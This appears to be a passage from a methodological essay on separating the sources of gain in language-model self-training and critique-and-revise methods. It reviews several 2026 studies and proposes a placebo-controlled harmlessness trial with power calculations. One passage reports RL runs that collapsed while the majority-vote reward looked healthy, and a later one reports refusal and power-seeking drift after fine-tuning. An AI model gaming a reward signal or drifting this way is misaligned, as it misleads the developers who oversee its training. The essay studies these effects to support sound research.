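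The experiment shows that a gain in one model family, on one well-known benchmark, is poor evidence that a model has learned from the feedback. It doesn't show that feedback is useless, since correct rewards still did 7.7 points better than random ones, and the content of the reward seems to have mattered much more in other model families.

### Retry prompts in self-training

In STaR, a model trains on its own correct solutions. When it gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint, writes a solution that leads to that answer, and trains on the solution with the hint removed. An obvious test is to replace the hint with something useless.

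An informal project from May 2026 tried several ways of responding to incorrect answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *STaR "Try Again" (3-seed)* reports the results of telling the model only that its answer was incorrect and that it should try again carefully. The other versions added a hint or left out the retry.

| What the model saw before its second attempt | Successful retries | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
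|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | about 60% | 12.0 |
| A nonsense word | about 45% | 10.8 |
| A wrong answer | about 42% | 9.8 |
| Only an instruction to try again | about 49% | 8.8 |
| No retry, but 16 ordinary attempts | – | 1.4 |

The project concluded that the content of the hint is irrelevant and that the notice of failure produces the improvement. The figures don't support the claim about content. It rests on overlapping confidence intervals, which can't establish that two conditions are equivalent, and the project ran each condition only three times. All three runs with the correct answer gained more than any of the three with the bare instruction. Final accuracy was 52.8% with the correct answer and 48.9% with the bare instruction.

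*Gold-Answer STaR / SD-Zero (3-seed)* attributes this gap to the larger number of training examples, about 3,900 correct retries instead of 3,200. That is reasonable, but elsewhere in the table the nonsense word led to fewer correct retries than the bare instruction and a larger gain. With so few runs, these small differences may be noise. The untrained model's score ranged from 38.2% to 41.5% in the runs with the bare instruction.

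Although the prompt contained no information about the answer, the training did, because every retry condition used an answer key to identify wrong solutions and to select the retries that were good enough for training. *STaR Wrong Answers (3-seed)* makes the same point about misleading hints, which do little damage because the filter removes the solutions they spoil.

*Search-RSI* (2026) reports the opposite result for AI agents that answer questions by searching for a chain of connected facts. On tasks the agent had failed in every earlier attempt, plain retries rarely succeeded. A hint from another task produced almost no successful attempts to train on and led to no gain, whereas a hint about the right chain of facts helped considerably. A stronger teacher wasn't needed, since demonstrations from a larger outside agent were only 0.1 points better than the agent's own.

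The two results are easy to reconcile if retrying helps when a model can already solve many of the problems it failed. The small Qwen model solved about half of its failed problems on a second try. If a model can't find the answer without help, retrying produces nothing for the filter to keep.

Even correct information can harm training. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to the same problems with and without seeing the answer. Training on the solutions written with the answer in view, and with a request to reach it, led to accuracy 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. With a neutral instruction, accuracy was only about one point lower. The model saw the answer both times, so the request probably caused most of the drop, perhaps by encouraging solutions that worked backwards from the answer.

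Information about how to solve a problem seems to help more in training than the final answer does. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model with extra information teaches one without it, cites a comparison on a set of Chinese examinations. The student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints.

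Some of the gain in this kind of training is sharpening, in which a model becomes more reliable at problems it can already solve. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), a small Qwen model improved most on problems it had always failed when answering directly. But the untrained model solved 62% of the same problems when it could reason at length first, and the tests after training also allowed that reasoning.

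### An untrained model that appeared to learn

Many researchers now measure what self-training adds by tracking which problems a model starts or stops solving, instead of relying on its average score. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this is in *Phantom Gains* by putting a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as several trained copies. Any change in the frozen copy's results had to be an artefact.

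They first tested the frozen model twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, taking one answer per problem and always choosing the most probable next token. Between the two runs, the model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. The main cause was batching. When a server handles many requests together, its calculations vary slightly between runs, which can change a token and then the rest of the answer. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests were sent at once, and 4 of 200 changed when they were sent one at a time.

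Taking 128 answers per problem nearly solved this. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as learned or forgotten only if its share of correct answers clearly crossed 50%. By that standard, one problem counted as forgotten and none as learned for the frozen model.

Claims about new abilities need a different measure, because a model can improve on problems it already solved occasionally. Under a common rule, a model has gained an ability if it failed a problem in every attempt before training and solves it at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to the frozen model on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model failed 25 of the problems in all 128 attempts. When tested again without further training, it solved 7 of those 25.

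Each of the seven was a single lucky success. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, it will fail all the first 128 attempts about 28% of the time, since $0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$. In the next 128 attempts, it has a 72% chance of at least one success. About a fifth of such problems would therefore appear to go from unsolvable to solvable without any training.

Requiring two successes removed all seven false gains, but the false-gain rate was still 5.8% across the 110 ordered comparisons that Xu and colleagues made among 11 separate tests of the untrained model. Their final method drops the threshold. It pools the 11 tests, a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checks whether the trained model's success rate on each problem is significantly higher than this baseline, with a correction for testing many problems. When they held out each test of the untrained model in turn and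 treated it as the "after" test, the method found no false gains.

They then compared several ways of training on the same stream of problems. In self-training, the model learned from its own solutions, filtered by either the answer key or a majority vote. In distillation, it learned from the solutions of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The last column counts improvements among the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

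| Training | Change in AIME accuracy, by run (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, kept by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, kept by answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded by majority vote | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation, kept by answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen control) | – | 0 |

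Self-training mostly improved what the model could already do, while distillation from the stronger teacher also improved results on problems the model had hardly ever solved. Extra examples don't explain the difference, because the methods that trained on written solutions all used similar numbers of them. Distillation's larger overall gain doesn't explain it either, since its effect on rarely solved problems was greater than that gain would predict. The evidence is too limited to settle whether this extends to problems the model had never solved, because there were only ten of these. Distillation improved results on five of them over its three runs, against two for self-training, and this difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that distillation created new abilities.

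The frozen control also confirmed that some changes were real. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, training on solutions kept by the answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points in one run. Although the average does not show it, the model also lost 106 problems in that run that it had previously solved more often than not. Noise alone would account for about eight of these losses.

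Other artefacts made the trained models look worse than they were. Distillation taught the student to write long answers like its teacher's, so a fixed length limit cut off 65.3% of them, up from 16.5%. Without a check on length, distillation would have looked like the most destructive method. In a safety test with ten prompts, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 10 points lower after self-training, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts.

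All three reinforcement-learning runs eventually collapsed into endless repetition. In one, the majority vote that supplied the rewards became more accurate and more unanimous just as the model was breaking down, so developers who watched only the feedback would have thought training was going well.

The study covers one model family and three short rounds of training, and Xu and colleagues say it can't rule out larger gains from longer self-training. It also involved no written critiques, since the model learned from solutions selected using an answer key or a vote. The results therefore set a standard of evidence for training on critiques but don't show whether such training works.

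### Training with written critiques

The strongest case that the content of critiques matters comes from Critique-GRPO, a method Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing. When that happens in Critique-GRPO, the model receives a critique of each failed attempt, tries again, and trains on some of the new attempts along with the old ones.

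The study included versions with much less information, which makes it more useful than a comparison with ordinary training alone. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only (best version) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Retry after a notice that the solution is incorrect | 44.6% | 66.0% |
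| Retry after the notice and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Retry after a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The bare notice works much like a placebo critique, and it produced more than 40% of the gain over rewards alone. The full critiques added another 2.5 and 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried each kind of feedback on problems that a trained Qwen2.5 model kept failing. The model eventually solved 55% of them with full critiques but only 7% with the bare notice, and adding the correct answer did not help. This suggests that the explanation of the error matters more than the answer.

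A stronger critic could have caused that effect by passing on its own solutions. The main Qwen2.5 experiments used GPT-4o, a much more capable model, as the critic. But when Qwen3-8B criticised its own attempts, it reached 68.1%, almost the same as with an outside critic. For that model at least, the gain doesn't seem to depend on a stronger critic.

The averages are less reliable than they look because two of the eight tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, have only 40 and 30 questions but count as much as the others. These two tests account for about 3.7 of the 4.4 points by which full critiques beat rewards alone for Qwen2.5. On the other six tests, the average advantage was about one point. For Qwen3-8B it was 1.7 points, modest but more evenly spread.

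Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Removing a penalty on large changes to the model raised Qwen2.5's score by 1.5 points, language feedback added 0.6, choosing better retries added 0.7, and giving extra weight to successful but unfamiliar retries added 3.1. The critiques' total contribution could be more than 0.6 points, because the last two steps use retries that the critiques made possible. As in Jacobson's trial of cognitive therapy, each component's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the components were added. Testing the extra weighting on retries that followed the bare notice would show how much of the 3.1 points depends on critiques.

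Another weakness of the comparison between the full critique and the bare notice is that the two versions differed in their rewards as well as in what the model read before its retry. A rule based on the answer key set the rewards in the bare-notice version, while the critic's own verdict on each solution set them in the full-critique version. The full critiques also differed from the bare notice in length and form. Using critiques shuffled between questions as the control would have kept both roughly equal.

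Zhang and colleagues compared three critics for the Qwen2.5 model. Qwen2.5 scored an average of 48.0% with DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to criticise mathematical solutions. It scored 47.1% with GPT-4o and 46.8% with Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. A small trained critic can evidently work as well as a far larger general model. But each critic both explained the errors and decided the rewards, so DeepCritic's slight lead could come from better explanations, more accurate verdicts or chance.

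## A trial design that separates the sources of gain

Each of the experiments described so far controlled for some of the rival explanations. A single study could control for most of them by giving a model the same requests several times and changing one part of the procedure each time. Harmlessness is a hard test case because it has no answer key.

Suppose researchers collect 2,000 requests. Half are harmful, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The other half only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. Without the second half, a method could win by refusing everything. The researchers instruct the judges to prefer the answer that avoids harm and still gives whatever help is safe.

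The judges compare each arm (condition) of the trial with the same reference, which is an extra single answer from the same model and prompt. These comparisons give each arm a win rate.

### The arms and what they estimate

| Arm | What the model does | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Answers once, from a careful prompt that defines harm | Against the reference: noise, since the expected win rate is 50% |
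| Re-solving | Answers afresh under the revision instructions, without the draft | Against a single answer: the wording of those instructions |
| Revision without critique | Rewrites the draft | Against re-solving: having a draft to work from |
| Placebo critique | Rewrites the draft after general remarks that match a real critique in length, tone and verdict | Against revision without critique: the form of a critique |
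| Another answer's critique | Rewrites the draft after a real critique of an answer to a different request | Against the placebo: general advice about harm |
| Real critique | Rewrites the draft after a critique of that draft | Against another answer's critique: what the critique says about this draft |
| Equal-budget sampling | Writes several fresh answers, from which a selector picks one without knowing the arms | Against a real critique: whether critique is a good use of the computation |

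The single answer also serves as the draft, so every revision starts from the same text. If $W$ is an arm's win rate, the total gain is the sum of five steps, which extends the identity that Ning and colleagues used:

$$\begin{aligned} W_{\text{real}} - W_{\text{single}} = {} & \underbrace{(W_{\text{re-solve}} - W_{\text{single}})}_{\text{instructions}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{revise}} - W_{\text{re-solve}})}_{\text{draft}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{placebo}} - W_{\text{revise}})}_{\text{form}} \\ & + \underbrace{(W_{\text{other}} - W_{\text{placebo}})}_{\text{general advice}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{real}} - W_{\text{other}})}_{\text{this critique}} \end{aligned}$$

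Ning and colleagues chose not to use real text from other questions as a placebo, because it might carry useful information. The risk is high with harmlessness, since "this reply helps someone break the law" is a fair criticism of many different answers. Researchers testing harmlessness should therefore take placebo critiques from a different kind of harm, and keep the general placebo as well.

For the sampling arm, researchers need to record the tokens each arm actually used, including hidden reasoning. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that builds prediction models automatically, describes how a nominal budget can mislead. Two of the systems treated the time limit as strict, while the paper's own system checked it only between rounds of work.

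### Extra arms for a method that trains the model

If developers train a model on the revisions, the study also needs to compare trained copies. Every copy gets the same requests, number of examples and amount of training, apart from a frozen control that gets none. The copies train on different answers:

- single answers, to measure the effect of training on these requests at all
- answers from equal-budget sampling
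- revisions that followed placebo critiques
- revisions that followed real critiques

The difference between the copy trained on revisions from real critiques and the copy trained on revisions from placebo critiques estimates how much the critiques' content adds to training. For a method that trains on AI preference labels, the placebo copy would learn from the same labels, shuffled between pairs of answers.

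Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows why the untrained model isn't enough. Kaplan trained models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before training, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. A comparison with the untrained model would blame harmful advice for a drop of 25 points, while a comparison with the model trained on correct advice gives 16. (Kaplan used only 35 such requests, so the drop after correct advice could be chance.)

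The same experiment is a reason to test trained models both with and without reasoning. Kaplan also tested whether models would turn down power or resources they didn't need. The Qwen model trained on three-quarters harmful answers did about as well as the one trained on correct advice when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, although that estimate is uncertain. Reasoning could hide a difference between critique-trained and placebo-trained models in the same way.

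Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random starting points, since another run might turn out differently.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The intervals assume that two arms get different verdicts on 30% of requests if they share a draft and on 40% if they don't.

| Arm | Win rate | Compared with | Difference in points (95% interval) |
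|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 50% | – | – |
| Re-solving | 51% | Single answer | +1 (−1.8 to 3.8) |
| Revision without critique | 57% | Re-solving | +6 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placebo critique | 63% | Revision without critique | +6 (3.6 to 8.4) |
| Another answer's critique | 64% | Placebo critique | +1 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Real critique | 67% | Another answer's critique | +3 (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Equal-budget sampling | 65% | Real critique | −2 (−4.8 to 0.8) |

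The whole cycle gains 17 points over a single answer. To find how much depends on the critiques' content, the researchers compare real critiques with placebos request by request. Suppose that only the real-critique answer beats the reference on 340 requests, and only the placebo answer does on 260. The difference is 80 out of 2,000, or 4 points. If $d$ is the share of requests with different verdicts (600 out of 2,000) and $\delta$ is the difference, the standard error is

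$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 - 0.04^2}{2000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.4. Content therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Having a draft to rewrite contributes 6 points, and receiving anything in the form of a critique contributes another 6.

Without the placebo and the borrowed critiques, the researchers would have compared real critiques with revision alone. They would have found a difference of 10 points (7.6 to 12.4) and probably credited all of it to the critiques' content. That would have been two and a half times the effect of content estimated from the placebo comparison. If they had left out only the placebo, they would have known that borrowed critiques added 7 points, but not whether the critiques' form or their general advice was responsible.

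The result would also matter to a developer, who could keep 13 of the 17 points by using a stock of general remarks instead of writing a critique for every answer. It would still be unclear whether real critiques were better than sampling.

Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so the researchers should choose the decisive ones in advance. İşcan required a method to beat the baseline first and then its placebo, and real critiques do both here. These two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the second counts only if the first succeeds. The six differences in the table do need one. Under Holm's method, a standard correction, the third-smallest of six p-values must be below 0.0125. The 3-point advantage over borrowed critiques has a p-value of 0.014, so it narrowly misses that threshold.

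### Judges and checkable outcomes

Three models judge the answers, all from families that played no part in writing, criticising or selecting them. Each judge sees each pair once, with the two answers in random order, and the majority decides. The researchers give every arm the same target length and instruct the model to return only the finished answer, without mentioning a draft or a critique. Software then deletes leftover phrases such as "upon review" from all the answers.

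The researchers also need to test the judges. They can insert a dangerous instruction into one answer in some of the pairs. If the judges often miss it, a finding of no difference between arms would be weak evidence that no difference exists.

Two people also compare real-critique answers with placebo answers for 400 of the requests. Their judgments have a margin of error of about 5 points, so they could reveal a serious disagreement with the AI judges but could not confirm a small effect.

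Refusals are easier to check. Kaplan used a separate model to classify replies as refusing or complying, and it agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies. But with 35 harmful requests, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, so even an outcome that is easy to classify needs a large set of requests. The researchers should report refusals of harmful and safe requests separately, since a method that increases both has only made the model more cautious.

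### Asking the judges to guess the arm

After scoring, the judges read a sample of answers from the real-critique and placebo arms and guess which kind of critique each one followed, or answer "don't know". All these answers are revisions, so the judges can't identify the arm from signs of revision alone.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways of scoring such guesses. The Bang index for one arm is

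$$B = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all responses}}.$$

The index runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0. If judges guess right for 150 of 300 real-critique answers, guess wrong for 90 and answer "don't know" for 60, the index is 0.20. Some researchers treat anything below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding, but these limits are arbitrary, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues consider the estimate and its interval more informative.

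The index for one arm can be misleading on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed right, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. The patients could hardly tell the two treatments apart. Similarly, a judge who assumes that every answer followed a real critique will score 1 in the arm with real critiques and −1 in the other.

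Correct guesses can also reflect real differences in quality. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a doctor takes tissue from the lining of the womb to try to help a woman conceive. The trials found no evidence that it worked. Yet among women who guessed at the end, all nine who had become pregnant after the real procedure thought they had received it, as did five of the eight who had become pregnant after the sham. They seem to have inferred the treatment from the outcome. In the drug trial *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 12 of the 26 patients who correctly guessed that they were taking a placebo gave lack of improvement as their only reason.

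A judge may likewise assume that the better answer followed the real critique. If critiques work, that guess will often be right, even when the wording contains no clues. In *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) developed a correction that estimates what a trial would have found if only half the guesses had been right. They tested it on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect but patients' expectations improved their results. The ordinary analysis found a significant effect in 78% of these trials, and the corrected one in 3%. But Szigeti and colleagues warn that the correction can hide a true effect if patients guess right because they really have improved.

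They suggest asking people to give reasons for their guesses and say how confident they are. A language model's stated reason may not explain its guess, so AI researchers should also test the bias directly by naming the arm in a random half of the comparisons. If naming the arm widens the lead of real critiques over placebos by only one point, imperfect guessing has probably added no more than that.

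### Proponents, sceptics and equal tuning

A proponent of critique and a sceptic should run the study together. The proponent writes the instructions for real critiques, and the sceptic writes those for the sampling arm. The sceptic also writes the placebos, because a sceptic has an incentive to make them convincing. The proponent can veto any placebo that contains information about the draft. Both must approve the prompt for the single answer.

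This arrangement resembles the mixed teams in therapy research. The protocol in *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders* gives each therapy its own committed trainers, supervisors and therapists, with equal support and hours.

For AI methods, equal support means tuning each method equally well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Most of the claimed speed advantages over AdamW, a standard optimiser, disappeared with fair tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

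In the harmlessness study, each side could test 20 versions of its prompt on the same 200 practice requests. The arms with real, borrowed and placebo critiques share one revision instruction, and the two sides should choose the version with the best average result across all three arms. Tuning it on real critiques alone might produce an instruction to fix every fault listed, which is bad advice when the listed faults aren't real.

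*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a competition in which the problems stay sealed until all entrants have frozen their submissions, and the same software then runs every entry. The same rule would work here, with a third party holding the 2,000 requests until both sides had fixed their prompts and registered the main comparisons, the exclusion rules and the size of difference they would consider negligible. İşcan's rule for unplanned findings is also worth adopting. An effect that researchers notice while exploring the data would count only if it appeared again in fresh answers.

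The analyst can work with coded arm names until the report is finished. *Investigator bias/allegiance* (2023), an entry in a glossary of therapy research, describes this idea, but its author had never seen a therapy trial that used it. Implementing it in an AI evaluation would take a few lines of code.

Some evidence suggests that such collaborations are workable. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 researchers from 13 of them. The projects took more effort at the start than ordinary ones, but conflicts were mostly minor and most participants rated the results highly. Few projects produced a clear winner. All the respondents came from projects that were complete or nearly complete, so these findings are probably too favourable.

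The two sides may still disagree about what the results mean. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a neutral group agreed on the predictions and analyses with both sides in advance. The neutral group then reported the results against them, and each side added its own interpretation. A report on a critique-and-revise trial could do the same.

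### How many requests are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

requests. With $d = 0.30$, detecting 3 points takes about 2,600. The 2,000 requests in the example can reliably detect 3.4 points.

Several answers per request can replace some of the requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

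$$n = \frac{7.85\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference varies between requests, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness of each arm's results, and $K$ is the number of answers per request. If each of the three variances is 0.10, going from one answer to four halves the number of requests, from 2,600 to 1,300. It also doubles the total number of answers, so it makes sense mainly when good requests are scarce.

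These formulas assume that the requests are unrelated. Miller found that accounting for the connections between questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The 2,000 requests should therefore be separate requests, not 400 requests each worded five ways.

In the example, real critiques beat sampling by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Suppose both sides had agreed to treat any difference within 3 points as negligible. An equivalence test would then require the 90% interval to lie entirely between −3 and +3. (Researchers use 90% because they test each limit separately at the 5% level.) The 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, so we can conclude neither that critique is better nor that the two methods are equivalent.

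This comparison would need about 3,800 requests to show equivalence within 3 points, even if the true difference were zero. When a study falls short, the researchers can follow Kaplan and report the narrowest margin the data support, which is 4.3 points here. Readers can then decide whether a difference of that size matters to them.

### Objections to the design

The full design is expensive. With two fresh answers and a selection step in the sampling arm, it takes about 22,000 model calls to produce the answers and 42,000 to judge them, plus 800 human comparisons. Sharing drafts and critiques across arms limits the expense, as does having people judge only the most important comparison. Researchers can also run the trial in stages, as in İşcan's protocol, which allows a final round of testing only for methods that have beaten both the baseline and the placebo.

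The placebos are artificial, since nobody would deliberately use a critique with no relevant content, but they can measure one source of the gain without being useful themselves. A more serious objection is that a strange placebo might confuse the model and make real critiques look better than they are. Revision without critique provides a check, because a harmful placebo should score lower than no critique. In the example, the placebo scored 6 points higher. A placebo could still help in one way and harm in another, so the result would be more convincing if the general placebo and the borrowed critiques gave similar scores.

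The hardest objection is that the steps may interact, so that the size of each depends on what else is in the prompt. Ning and colleagues accept this and treat the steps as changes within one procedure. An eighth arm would test the most obvious interaction by giving the model the real critique without the draft. If this arm scored 55%, critiques would add 4 points without a draft (55% against 51%) and 10 with one (67% against 57%). Given Huang's results on the concept-coverage task, the researchers should also repeat the main comparison with a less careful first prompt.

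### A smaller version

A small team could keep four arms, namely single answer, equal-budget sampling, placebo critique and real critique. The single answer needs no extra generation because it is also the draft. With 1,000 requests and two outside judges, each seeing every pair in both orders, the study needs 16,000 judgements. A colleague who doubts the method can write the placebos, and the team can check 100 pairs by hand and register its plan before starting. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes, applies Holm's correction to every comparison and accounts for related questions.

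This version can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between real and placebo critiques. If the true difference were 4 points, as in the example, the trial would have about a 64% chance of detecting it. It also can't separate the effect of having a draft from the effect of a critique's form, or the effect of a critique's general advice from that of its remarks about the particular answer.
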